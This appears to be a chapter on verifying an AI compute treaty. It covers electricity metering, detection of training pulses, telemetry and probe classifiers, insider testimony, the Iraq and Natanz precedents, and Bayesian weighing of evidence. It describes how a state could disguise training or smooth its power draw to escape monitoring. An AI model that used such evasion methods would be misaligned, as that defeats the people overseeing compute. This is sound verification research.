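Electricity records can expose hidden computing if the utility wants to find it. Malaysia's state-owned utility, Tenaga Nasional, had a strong motive to look because it was losing money to cryptocurrency miners who stole electricity. Since 2020 it has identified nearly 14,000 premises where this happened. A utility that took orders from a government with a secret data center would have a motive to hide the computing, and the government could edit the utility's records as it can customs data.

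National totals are harder to falsify than site records because outsiders can compare them with fuel imports, the output of known power stations and electricity trade with neighbors. But they are too coarse to reveal the example run, which draws 45 MW, or about 0.1% of demand in a country that uses 45 GW on average. No outside estimate of national demand is that precise. An analyst should still ask for site records early, because later evidence could contradict the figures a state has supplied.

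### Meters installed by agreement

A meter on the site's power supply would measure electricity use far more accurately than any image could. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might be enough for a whole data center. The treaty body would have to install and seal them, and inspectors would have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. Inspectors could also check the readings against the cooling equipment and the heat the site gives off. They could protect the operator's secrets by reading the logs on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do.

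No treaty body appears to have metered an AI data center yet. The existing measurements come from operators and from researchers who had permission to be on site. They show that metering works technically, and that estimating computing from power introduces more error than measuring the power.

### One site in the example state

Suppose the largest of the example state's 14 declared sites holds 100,000 H100s and draws 140 MW at full load. The state has declared that the chips are busy 60% of the time. Sealed meters show an average of 126 MW over 90 days. If idle chips account for 30% of the full load, then

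power = 140 MW × (0.3 + 0.7 × busy share).

A busy share of 60% would give about 101 MW. Solving for 126 MW gives a busy share of

(126 ÷ 140 − 0.3) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 86%.

The difference of about 26 percentage points is equivalent to roughly 26,000 chips running full time. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would perform close to 8×10^25 FLOP over 90 days and reach the treaty limit in 114 days.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

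| Assumption | Implied busy share | Unexplained chips | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 86% | 26,000 | 7.9×10^25 |
| Idle draw is 21% of full load | 87% | 27,000 | 8.4×10^25 |
| Idle draw is 40% of full load | 83% | 23,000 | 7.2×10^25 |
| Hot weather raised the cooling overhead from 10% to 20% | 75% | 15,000 | 4.6×10^25 |
| True full load is 130 MW | 96% | 36,000 | 1.1×10^26 |
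| True full load is 150 MW | 77% | 17,000 | 5.3×10^25 |

Idle draw hardly affects the result, but cooling and the full-load figure do. The analyst should therefore not accept a full-load figure calculated from the manufacturer's ratings. If this site's servers behaved like the one at Brookhaven and cooling added 10%, 100,000 H100s would draw at most about 116 MW. A reading of 126 MW would then mean either that the building was less efficient than assumed or that it held more chips than the state declared, about 9,000 more if all of them ran at full load. Inspectors could settle the question by counting the servers and watching the operator run every chip at full load for an hour.

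A site that serves users also draws more power in the evening than overnight, so a single reading of 126 MW would be compatible with an average of 101 MW.

The expected load of 101 MW is an estimate, even if the meter is perfect. If its average error were 11.4%, like that of the model by Newkirk and colleagues, it would typically be wrong by about 11 MW. The gap of 25 MW is a little over twice that, which is enough to justify questions but not to prove a violation.

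### The pulse of a training run

Second-by-second changes in the electricity load provide information that the average does not. Training runs in short steps. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data, then all the chips stop to combine their results before the next step. They draw close to their maximum power while calculating and close to idle power while exchanging data. Because thousands of chips do this at the same time, the whole building's load rises and falls with each step.

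Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, documented these swings with readings from racks of H100s in a large training job. Most of the variation fell between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, and they report that swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts at scale. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new rack power supply, reports that a single H100's power draw drops by 80% almost instantly. By that figure, the power draw of the 32,500 chips in the example run would swing by about 18 MW. Serving users may synchronize smaller groups of servers and so cause smaller fluctuations, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

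Researchers at the three companies were worried about the grid, because a load that pulses at the wrong frequency can damage generators. The same pulses could also help verification. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) points out that oscillations forced at these frequencies spread across an entire interconnected grid. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW. A neighboring country on the same grid could, in principle, record such pulses without the host state's help. But the example run's swing in power is less than a tenth of the Florida oscillation, and nobody appears to have identified a particular training run this way.

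A meter at the site would pick up a much stronger signal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a verifier who records a whole facility's power for 300 seconds and looks for a regular oscillation, at 0.9 cycles per second in its example. A recording of that length can separate frequencies about 0.003 cycles per second apart, so a steady oscillation should stand out from irregular demand. The study takes its load values from a published model of training, so it tests the method on simulated power rather than in a working data center.

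The training pulse is also disappearing for lawful reasons. Utilities limit how fast a large customer's load may change, and operators can comply in several ways. Choukse and colleagues built software called Firefly that gives chips filler calculations whenever their power drops, which slows training by less than 5%. Nvidia has equipped its GB200 systems with adjustable power floors and limits on sudden power changes. *EasyRider* stores energy in the rack, so that the load on the grid changes gradually over 30 seconds or more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from a large working cluster.

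A flat load is therefore no evidence that a site is only serving users. Filler calculations also complicate the check because they use electricity without doing useful work. The example site might be running declared training 60% of the time and using the extra 25 MW to keep its load steady. An inspector would need to ask which smoothing methods the operator uses, and could then ask the operator to run the site without them for a short period.

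### Telling training from other work, chip by chip

Measurements on individual chips avoid some of these problems, since a battery in the rack smooths only the power the rack draws from outside. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether software could identify training from such measurements.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second, without looking at the code or data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 chip and made five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. In their recordings, training was easiest to recognize at the end of each step, when the chip updates the model's weights and its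 power briefly dips.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the readings | The chip's own sensors | An outside probe |
| Hardware | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| Ordinary and disguised work tested | 1,404 runs | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings |
| Accuracy on the main test | 98.2%, training against everything else | 97%, training against serving and non-AI work |
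| Hardest disguised training | 43% to 87% | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

The first method has a weakness against a state because the operator controls the software that reports the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that some hardware protection stops anyone from altering the readings. An outside probe doesn't depend on the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard one at each monitored chip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that this would probably require continuous monitoring on site.

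Both experiments were far smaller than a treaty violation. The models in the probe study had 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, small enough for one chip, while a run at the limit would use tens of thousands of chips. The results carried over fairly well to unfamiliar cases. The probe's 97% is for models that the classifier had not seen, and the telemetry classifier generally stayed above 90% when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on one type of data center chip and tested it on another. It did much worse between consumer and data center chips.

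Even with accuracy near 98%, the telemetry classifier would raise many false alarms across a whole country. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. If all of the example state's million H100-equivalents were serving users, at that rate it would flag about 31,000 of them as training chips, almost as many as the 32,500 in a training run at the limit. Inspectors could raise the threshold for a flag, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real training. They could also learn which lawful jobs cause the errors and check those separately.

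Disguised training is the more serious difficulty, because a government set on cheating would test its methods in advance. Mixing training with other work was the hardest disguise to detect in the probe study. But the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a state using them would need about 45,000 to 106,000 chips to finish the example run in 90 days. Using more chips would make the run easier to notice in the chip ledger and the electricity records.

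### Accounting for all computing with sensors

In compute accounting, a site shows that its declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. The method does not depend on recognizing training. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do it with sensors that measure how much computing the site performs.

In the first, electricity meters on the power supply to each server, or group of servers, count the hours during which chips are active. Inspectors then calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently:

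chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization).

At the example site, the declared work comes to about 1.85×10^26 FLOP over the quarter, or 130 million chip-hours at 40% utilization. The metered electricity corresponds to 185 million chip-hours, which leaves 55 million unexplained by the declared work. That is nearly four-fifths of the 70 million chip-hours that a run at the limit requires.

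The result depends on the assumed utilization. Baker and colleagues recommend a high estimate, so that a state cannot gain hidden chip-hours by running its declared work faster than inspectors expect. But if inspectors assumed 50% and an honest site reached 40%, they would count its declared 130 million chip-hours as only 104 million, leaving 26 million apparently unexplained. The proposed remedy is to help honest operators reach the assumed utilization, with compensation if necessary.

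The second way is to calculate operations directly from measured power. Inspectors multiply the energy a chip uses by the number of operations it performs per unit of energy, then compare the total with the declared operations. The number of operations per unit of energy varies with the number format, the traffic between the chip and its memory, the clock speed and the cooling. Time of day also has an effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, throughput varied by 1% to 2% between day and night. During training, chips often recalculate intermediate results to avoid storing them, so they perform more operations than the declared run needs. Inspectors have to agree with the operator on how large this excess may be. A ban on recalculation would be simple to check but would make training considerably less efficient.

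In the third, inspectors compare the detailed pattern of power and data traffic with the pattern the declared work should produce. They could obtain the expected pattern by running the same work on similar chips in a trusted facility, although a chip with a hidden modification might behave differently there. This is the most direct use of the classification experiments, but inspectors must confirm from sensor data that a chip is doing one particular job, whereas the classifiers only had to recognize training in general.

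All three need a separate check that the declared work is real. An operator could pad a program with unnecessary instructions to account for more computing than the task requires, so inspectors would have to examine the code or re-run samples of it.

The proposal is also a large engineering project. Small error margins might require a sensor for every AI chip, and one estimate put Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024 alone at 1.5 million to 2 million. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share of computing. This is a problem for the example treaty, since 3.25% of the fleet's chip-hours in a quarter is enough for a violation.

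### When the total power matches

Suppose the example site had declared that its chips were busy all the time, serving existing models to users. The expected load would be 140 MW. If the meters read 140 MW, the two figures would match whatever the chips were doing. A third of the chips could complete a run at the limit in 90 days, or all of them could do it in 29. More accurate meters would not help, because the expected total would already be correct.

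Counting chip-hours can't expose the false description either, because that requires checking the type of work. Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying work from outside measurements such as power is likely difficult when the opponent is a state. Temporary access to the operator's code would make it more feasible, since inspectors could record the measurements each declared type of work produces on that site's hardware. They would have to repeat this whenever the operator changed its models or chips.

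They consider it more promising to make the declared work the only work a site can do efficiently. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data at every step, while a site serving text to users sends out little more than the text. Inspectors could divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The site could still answer users' questions, but its chips could not efficiently join one large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the cables and would have to keep monitoring them, but they would not need access to the code. The restriction would suit only sites that the state had declared for serving users, because lawful training below the limit needs the fast connections too.

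## Testimony from insiders and copies of records held abroad

The engineers who run a site's chips know whether the chips are training a new model or serving users, even when power readings can't show the difference. Some foreign companies that rent chips at the site or sell equipment to it also have part of the relevant information, in files the host state cannot edit.

### How many people would know

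A large training run needs many people. Engineers prepare the data, write code that keeps thousands of chips working together and deal with hardware failures, while managers approve the budget and assign the chips. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers on well-known models. OpenAI listed 287 for GPT-4 (85 of them "core" contributors), Meta 529 for Llama 3 (222 core) and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini (712 core).

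The developers define "contributor" differently, and all three lists probably leave out people who could report a violation, such as maintenance staff and suppliers. OpenAI's count also excludes Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure. But a state that repeated published methods could probably manage with fewer people than these teams, which were building frontier models.

The number of witnesses also depends on the form of false reporting. If the example state omitted a data center, builders, guards, chip and power suppliers, and finance staff could know something, in addition to the AI engineers and the officials who gave the order. If it recorded training as permitted work at a declared site, Baker and colleagues' list of likely witnesses would include only the researchers on the project, the officials, and any specialists who helped to deceive the monitoring equipment.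 An electrician there would see an ordinary data center. Fewer insiders would therefore know about the kind of false reporting that is hardest to detect from physical signals.

The specialists may be easier to reach than the rest. Academics interviewed for the same study estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers and Europe at least 200. Inspectors could identify most of the leading ones and offer them a way to report.

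### What a whistleblower program needs

Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year, and neither needs new technology. The usual model is the American SEC's program, which pays people who report securities fraud 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The program has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Wasil and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million.

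Those three people could safely call a lawyer. An engineer in the example state might be under a secrecy order and have a monitored phone, and the police would know where the engineer's family lives. Encrypted messaging doesn't help if a camera is pointed at the screen or the computer is compromised.

Baker and colleagues propose that the treaty body secure a small office near the provider, and that the treaty oblige the provider to send relevant staff there periodically. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit would not reveal who had talked. The provider might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. To detect this, inspectors could compare names with publications and social media, test whether visitors know what their job requires, and check that the headcount is normal for the work. An impostor could also report the deception.

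An employee may not know that a declaration is false. For example, someone who maintained a group of chips during a training run may not know that the declaration lists those chips as serving users. In the proposed procedure, the employee uses a computer that both sides supervise to read the part of the declaration that covers their own work. Neither side can see the screen, and the inspector learns only whether the employee disputes the contents. The inspector also takes a digital fingerprint of the file to confirm that it matches the version the state declared elsewhere.

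Whistleblowers still need protection after they report. Scher suggests extending asylum to their families, because a state can punish relatives who stay behind. Large rewards could encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for reports that other evidence confirms. They also propose agreeing in advance on what inspectors may ask staff, and the host state could ask its staff afterwards whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets.

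### Interviews and national intelligence

Interviews can reveal a violation even if no whistleblower comes forward, because several people who are lying have to keep their stories consistent. Suppose 30 of a provider's 500 staff know about a hidden run, and each would give something away in 10% of interviews. If inspectors interviewed 50 staff at random, they would have about a 26% chance of learning something. Interviewing all 500 would raise it to 96%. Sampling lowers the chance so much because inspectors may miss most or all of the few people who know. These numbers are invented, and a state that coached its staff would lower both chances.

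Who else attends an interview also matters. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff, and suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from the inspectors but not from the host state. Scher and Thiergart prefer interviews in neutral places, with safety guarantees.

Researchers also disagree about lie detectors. Scher would fund research into them and treat even a weak signal as a reason to investigate further, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

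National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications, and follow payments for chips or unusual hiring without the host state's consent. Whistleblowers may still have access to places that agencies cannot reach. The notes to the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues give work inside military facilities as an example.

The treaty body would probably depend on its members for intelligence, since spying for itself would create new risks for every member. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly relies on voluntary tips from national agencies to find undeclared sites (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). But an agency that gives a tip may refuse to reveal its source, so other governments have to trust the agency or find their own evidence.

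### Small teams and automated research

The main objection to relying on insiders is that a state would use a small, vetted team. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organization as small as possible as a way to evade whistleblower programs, and Baker and colleagues accept that compartmentalization and loyalty could defeat even a good program. The table shows how much this matters by giving the chance that at least one person who knows about the run reports it while it is under way, assuming that each person has the same independent chance of doing so.

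| People who know | 0.1% chance each | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 72 | 7% | 30% | 77% |
| 287 (GPT-4's named contributors) | 25% | 76% | More than 99% |
| 529 (Llama 3's) | 41% | 93% | More than 99% |

The percentages per person are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for secret AI projects. Vetting would shrink the group and make each member less likely to talk. If a state replaced 287 ordinary employees, each with a 0.5% chance of reporting, with 30 loyal ones at 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall from 76% to 3%. Rewards, asylum and private ways to make contact make people more likely to talk. At 2% each, even a team of 30 would have a 45% chance of producing a report.

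A smaller team of engineers would probably take longer to fix problems, and a state that also wanted to deceive meters or inspectors would need extra specialists. Baker and colleagues argue that insiders strengthen the technical checks because every device the state has to defeat adds people who know about the deception.

AI systems now do part of the work that once needed those people. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an automated "research intern" that can do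 tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the research priorities.

None of these figures measures how many people would know about a secret run, and a company that automates a quarter of its research may keep all its staff. But if automation let a state cut a team of 287 by three-quarters, to 72, and each member had a 0.5% chance of reporting the run, the chance of at least one report would fall from 76% to 30%. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers and data center staff.

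Scher argues that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems used as engineers to refuse prohibited work and report it. A state could remove that training, but whoever removed it could become a witness.

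### Records outside the host state

Written records can provide evidence even if no insider has the courage to come forward, provided that a copy exists somewhere the host state has no power. Four kinds of record could matter to the example treaty. None has been tested under an AI treaty, so their value has to be judged from what each normally contains.

**Foreign customers' contracts and invoices** can help check whether the declared work took place. If the provider recorded the example run's 70 million chip-hours as sales to foreign companies at $2 each, those companies should hold invoices for about $140 million, and their banks should hold matching payments. Invoices for only $40 million would leave 50 million chip-hours unexplained. Customers' usage logs would be better evidence, because an invoice does not prove that anyone used the chips. The check fails if the provider attributes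 the false work to domestic customers, whom the state can also pressure. The treaty body should therefore ask for a full customer list before revealing which foreign companies have agreed to help.

**Equipment makers' service records** show what hardware a site contains. A foreign manufacturer may know which serial numbers it repaired, where it sent spare parts, and which building its engineers visited. If 2% of chips fail each year, an average declared site with 71,000 H100s would need about 1,400 replacements a year. If another 32,500 were hidden there, it would need about 2,100. Failure rates vary, so the analyst should compare similar sites rather than assume one rate. Makers of chillers and generators may also hold useful records, even when the chips came from a smuggler or a domestic factory.

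**Parent companies** often keep asset lists, budgets and audit papers for their foreign subsidiaries, which could reveal a building or a batch of chips missing from the declaration. A state-owned provider has no foreign parent to hold such records, and a local subsidiary of a foreign company may keep its detailed logs only inside the country.

**Digital fingerprints of logs** let inspectors detect changes made after the fingerprints were deposited. A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single entry produces a different number, and the number does not reveal the file's contents. Each of the example state's 14 data centers could send the treaty body one fingerprint a day, which would total about 160 kilobytes a year at 32 bytes each. If inspectors later demanded the logs, they could recalculate the fingerprints and compare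 them with the ones the treaty body holds.

Depositing fingerprints of its records forces a cheating state to settle on its false account while the run is happening, before it knows what foreign invoices or witnesses will show. A missed deposit would be visible within a day. Like any audit trail, fingerprints can't show that an entry was true when it was made.

The table sets these records and the three kinds of personal evidence against the four kinds of false reporting.

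| Evidence | Omitted data center | Understated chips | Training recorded as permitted work | Refusal or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Yes, with many possible witnesses | Yes | Yes, with few witnesses | Can reveal the reason |
| Interviews | Yes, if inspectors reach the right staff | Yes | Yes, if staff see the declaration | The state can refuse these too |
| National intelligence | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Needs no cooperation |
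| Foreign customers' records | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, for work credited to them | Can replace some withheld bills |
| Makers' service records | Yes, if they supplied the site | Yes | No | Can replace some withheld equipment lists |
| Parent companies' files | Yes, through spending | Yes, through asset lists | Sometimes | Can replace some withheld accounts |
| Deposited fingerprints | No | Only if the state alters a log later | Only if the state alters a log later | A missed deposit shows at once |

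### Iraq, 1982 to 1995

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In 1982, the year after Israel bombed another reactor at the site, Iraq secretly began work there on enriching uranium for a bomb. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by Davis and Kay, two of the later inspectors, estimates that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Its main method used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Foreign experts had dismissed this method as impractical and were not looking for it.

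The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programs. On 18 April Iraq replied that it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Nine days later, it declared some nuclear materials and facilities, but not the enrichment program.

During the first inspection in May, an Iraqi fled abroad and claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge magnetic separation project. His account helped inspectors make sense of a bombed site at Tarmiya, where one building had transformers for 132 MW but no obvious use for that much power. On 28 June guards refused to let a team into a military compound at Fallujah. Some inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed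 the convoy while Iraqi security men fired at them. Iraq admitted to a large secret enrichment program on 7 July, 80 days after its first declaration and about nine years after the work began.

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a weapon. In September a team of inspectors found the program's records in Baghdad, where officials had been moving them to avoid discovery. Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days before agreeing to let both sides copy the documents. About 70,000 pages sent to Vienna showed that Iraq was designing a bomb.

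Foreign companies had held part of the evidence throughout. Iraq had ordered the magnets' iron cores from a European foundry in a rough form that did not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories then finished them. The order had not exposed the program, but the foundry's drawing, which it later gave to the IAEA, helped confirm it.

Inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the country's military industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then invited the IAEA to talks and disclosed a 1990 crash program to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. It also led inspectors to a cache on a farm belonging to Kamel's family. The nuclear-related documents the IAEA collected ran to almost a million pages, according to an IAEA letter in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

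Kamel's testimony was less reliable than the documents. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the UN inspectors' record of their interview with him on 22 August, he confirmed that Rashdiyah was the hidden center of Iraq's work on centrifuges, another enrichment method. But when the IAEA's representative asked about the crash program that Iraq had just admitted, Kamel said it was "not true". His departure probably mattered most because the government expected him to talk and released material before he could. Inspectors had been in the country for four of the roughly five years that the crash program stayed secret.

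Iraq later denied that its intelligence service had played a role in the nuclear program, until inspectors produced copies of documents from the farm (UN Security Council, 1997). Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996 after promises of a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

### Natanz, 2002

Iran began secret work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and was building an enrichment plant near the town of Natanz by about 2000. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group described Natanz, slightly inaccurately, as a plant for making nuclear fuel.

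In December 2002 the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite images of Natanz. They showed large underground halls under construction, and the institute concluded that the site was probably a centrifuge plant. Analysts would have had little reason to study that stretch of desert if the exiles had not supplied the location. The images gave other governments evidence they could check themselves.

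The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003 and found more than 100 centrifuges already in place at a pilot plant. Iran planned to install about 50,000 in the main halls. It argued that its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An AI treaty with a similarly late deadline would let a state build a large data center in secret without breaking the treaty.

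The exile group gave its public warning at a press conference about two years after construction began and some 17 years after Iran started its centrifuge work. Satellite images confirmed it four months later, and inspectors arrived six months after the press conference. Some of the group's information was harder to check. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental organization, reported that the group had since named two more enrichment sites that independent sources had not confirmed.

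A nuclear plant stays in place while governments argue about access, but a 90-day training run would finish well before inspectors arrived if they were delayed as long as they were at Natanz. The treaty body would then have to rely on people who remembered the run, surviving logs or the trained model itself.

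## Deciding whether a mismatch is a violation

The analyst's findings about the example state could each have an innocent explanation. The undeclared 60 MW building may be an ordinary cloud data center, and the largest declared site may draw extra power because its cooling is inefficient. Suppose an engineer who has just left the provider tells the treaty body that her former colleagues are working on a large training run that the declaration does not mention. She may be mistaken or hold a grudge. The analyst has to judge how likely a violation is, given all three findings.

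### Combining the evidence

The standard method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. A 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the state has cheated, divided by the chance of seeing it if the state has complied. The starting suspicion and the percentages in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the state cheated | Chance of seeing it if the state complied | Factor |
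|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Power mismatch | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Insider report | 25% | 5% | 5 |

If the three findings are unrelated, the odds become

1/9 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 60/9 ≈ 6.7,

which is a probability of about 87%. The strongest finding on its own, the insider report, would have raised the suspicion only to 36%.

The multiplication is valid only if the innocent explanations are unrelated too. Suppose the provider's ordinary cloud business has grown quickly. The provider put up the new building for ordinary servers and also filled spare halls at the largest declared site with them, which raised the metered load there. A single innocent cause would then explain both the site and the power mismatch. If 40% of complying states with such a building also showed a power mismatch, the same share as among cheating states, the mismatch would have a factor of 40/40, or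 1. Only the site and the insider report would count:

1/9 × 3 × 5 = 15/9 ≈ 1.7,

or about 62%. If the overlap were partial and the mismatch kept a factor of 2, the answer would be 77%. The analyst should therefore test the shared explanation early, for example by asking foreign server makers what they delivered to the two addresses. The engineer's report needs a similar check, because it adds little if she is repeating a news story about the building.

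The calculation should also include checks that found nothing. If inspectors interviewed 50 of the provider's staff, with a 26% chance of learning about any hidden run, and learned nothing, the odds should be multiplied by 0.74, which would lower the probability from 87% to 83%. The chip ledger's gap of 100,000 H100-equivalents counts slightly against the state, because a gap that large is about 1.4 times as likely if the state has hidden 43,000 chips (enough to fill the new building) as if it has hidden none.

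The starting suspicion often matters more than any of these adjustments.

| Starting suspicion | All three findings count in full | Site and power count once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 13% |
| 10% | 87% | 62% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |
| 90% | More than 99% | 99% |

Some analysts would start near the bottom of the table. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat", and that Communist Party members would make sure nobody in China obeyed the rules. An analyst who began at 90% suspicion would need evidence 81 times as likely from a complying state as from a cheating one to get down to 10%. Governments that disagree this much about the starting figure may still agree on the factors, so a treaty body could publish those and let each government apply them to its own figure.

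### How sure the treaty body has to be

The probability needed for action depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose that acting against a complying state does harm C, and failing to act against a cheating one does harm M. Acting is the better choice if p, the probability of a violation, satisfies

p × M > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + M).

If wrongly imposing trade sanctions does four times as much harm as letting a violator go, sanctions are justified only when the probability of a violation is above 80%. An unnecessary inspection does far less harm. If it does a quarter as much harm as a missed violation, the threshold for an inspection is 20%. In the example state, a probability of 87% would justify sanctions and 62% would not, so the decision on sanctions depends on whether the site and the power mismatch share a cause. Either probability justifies an inspection.

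### False alarms and deterrence

Even a careful treaty body will often raise false alarms if it runs many checks. Suppose it runs six unrelated checks every quarter, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. A complying state would set off at least one alarm in about 71% of years. If the treaty body responded only when at least two checks raised alarms in the same quarter, it would respond to a complying state in about 12% of years, but it would miss a violator that set off only one.

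These errors also affect whether a state decides to cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring hardware, takes its rule from research on "covert adversaries", attackers who want to stay hidden. A state will be deterred if

detection probability × penalty > gain from cheating.

The detection probability here is the one for the least-watched route, because a rational violator would choose it. In the earlier example, that route was recording training as permitted work, which had a 15% chance of detection. If cheating is worth 10 units to the state, the penalty has to exceed 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67 units. Suppose inspectors moved staff from satellite images to interviews and meters, changing the three detection chances from 80%, 60% and 15% to 50%, 45% and 40%. The average chance would fall from 52% to 45%, but a penalty of just over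 25 units would be enough.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a complying state sometimes pays the penalty too. If f is the chance that it does, complying is the better choice only if

(detection probability − f) × penalty > gain from cheating.

With a detection probability of 15% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the penalty has to exceed 100 units instead of 67. If other governments dismissed half of all alarms as malfunctions, it would have to exceed 200. The working draft argues that a violator has less to fear if they expect others to excuse an anomaly as a malfunction, but that an agreement will soon collapse if it treats every technical fault as cheating. It proposes testing the monitoring system for typical false alarms before use, and agreeing on an escalation procedure that always ends by attributing an anomaly to error or malice.

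The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a fuller model of the decision. In simplified form, without their discount for future periods, a deal deters cheating if

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the most that the other side can offer for compliance (and withdraw after cheating), W is the value of success, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 30%, τ is 15%, W is 30 and k is 2, the reward for compliance has to be worth about 17.

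Coe and Vaynman's model makes deterrence look easier than it would be under an AI treaty, because it assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that everyone learns at once when arming succeeds. A state could keep a trained AI model secret. If monitoring were the only way to expose it, the chance of punishment in this example would fall to 15% and the reward would have to be worth about 47.

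Deterrence also affects how to read the evidence, because a violator who knew the weakest route would be unlikely to train in a 60 MW building that satellites can photograph. If only 30% of violators would have such a site, its factor would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the 62% would fall to 45%. An analyst should not rely too much on this argument, because governments misjudge what outsiders can see. Iraq and Iran both built large secret nuclear plants that outsiders eventually identified.

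### The steps after a mismatch

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings from least to most severe. The first is a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides, since arms control studies have found such commissions helpful. Inspectors can then investigate the suspicious site more closely, for example by sampling more of its logs and interviewing more of its staff. The added burden also gives the operator a reason to avoid careless mistakes. If closer inspection doesn't resolve the question, inspectors can ask to see more than an agreement normally allows. An automated test that had reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" might return more detail, and inspectors might eventually read the operator's code.

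Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds managed access, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties that increase in stages. Managed access lets inspectors visit a site but limits what they can see. For example, the operator might cover unrelated equipment. Daley cautions that detecting a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives the other parties information but no warning.

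The table applies these steps to the example state. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Deadline | What the treaty body asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Day 5 | The new building's operator, equipment and load; cooling records for the largest declared site |
| Focused inquiry | Day 15 | Server makers' delivery records; more log samples and interviews at both sites |
| Managed access | Day 20 | A count of the servers at both sites, with unrelated equipment covered |
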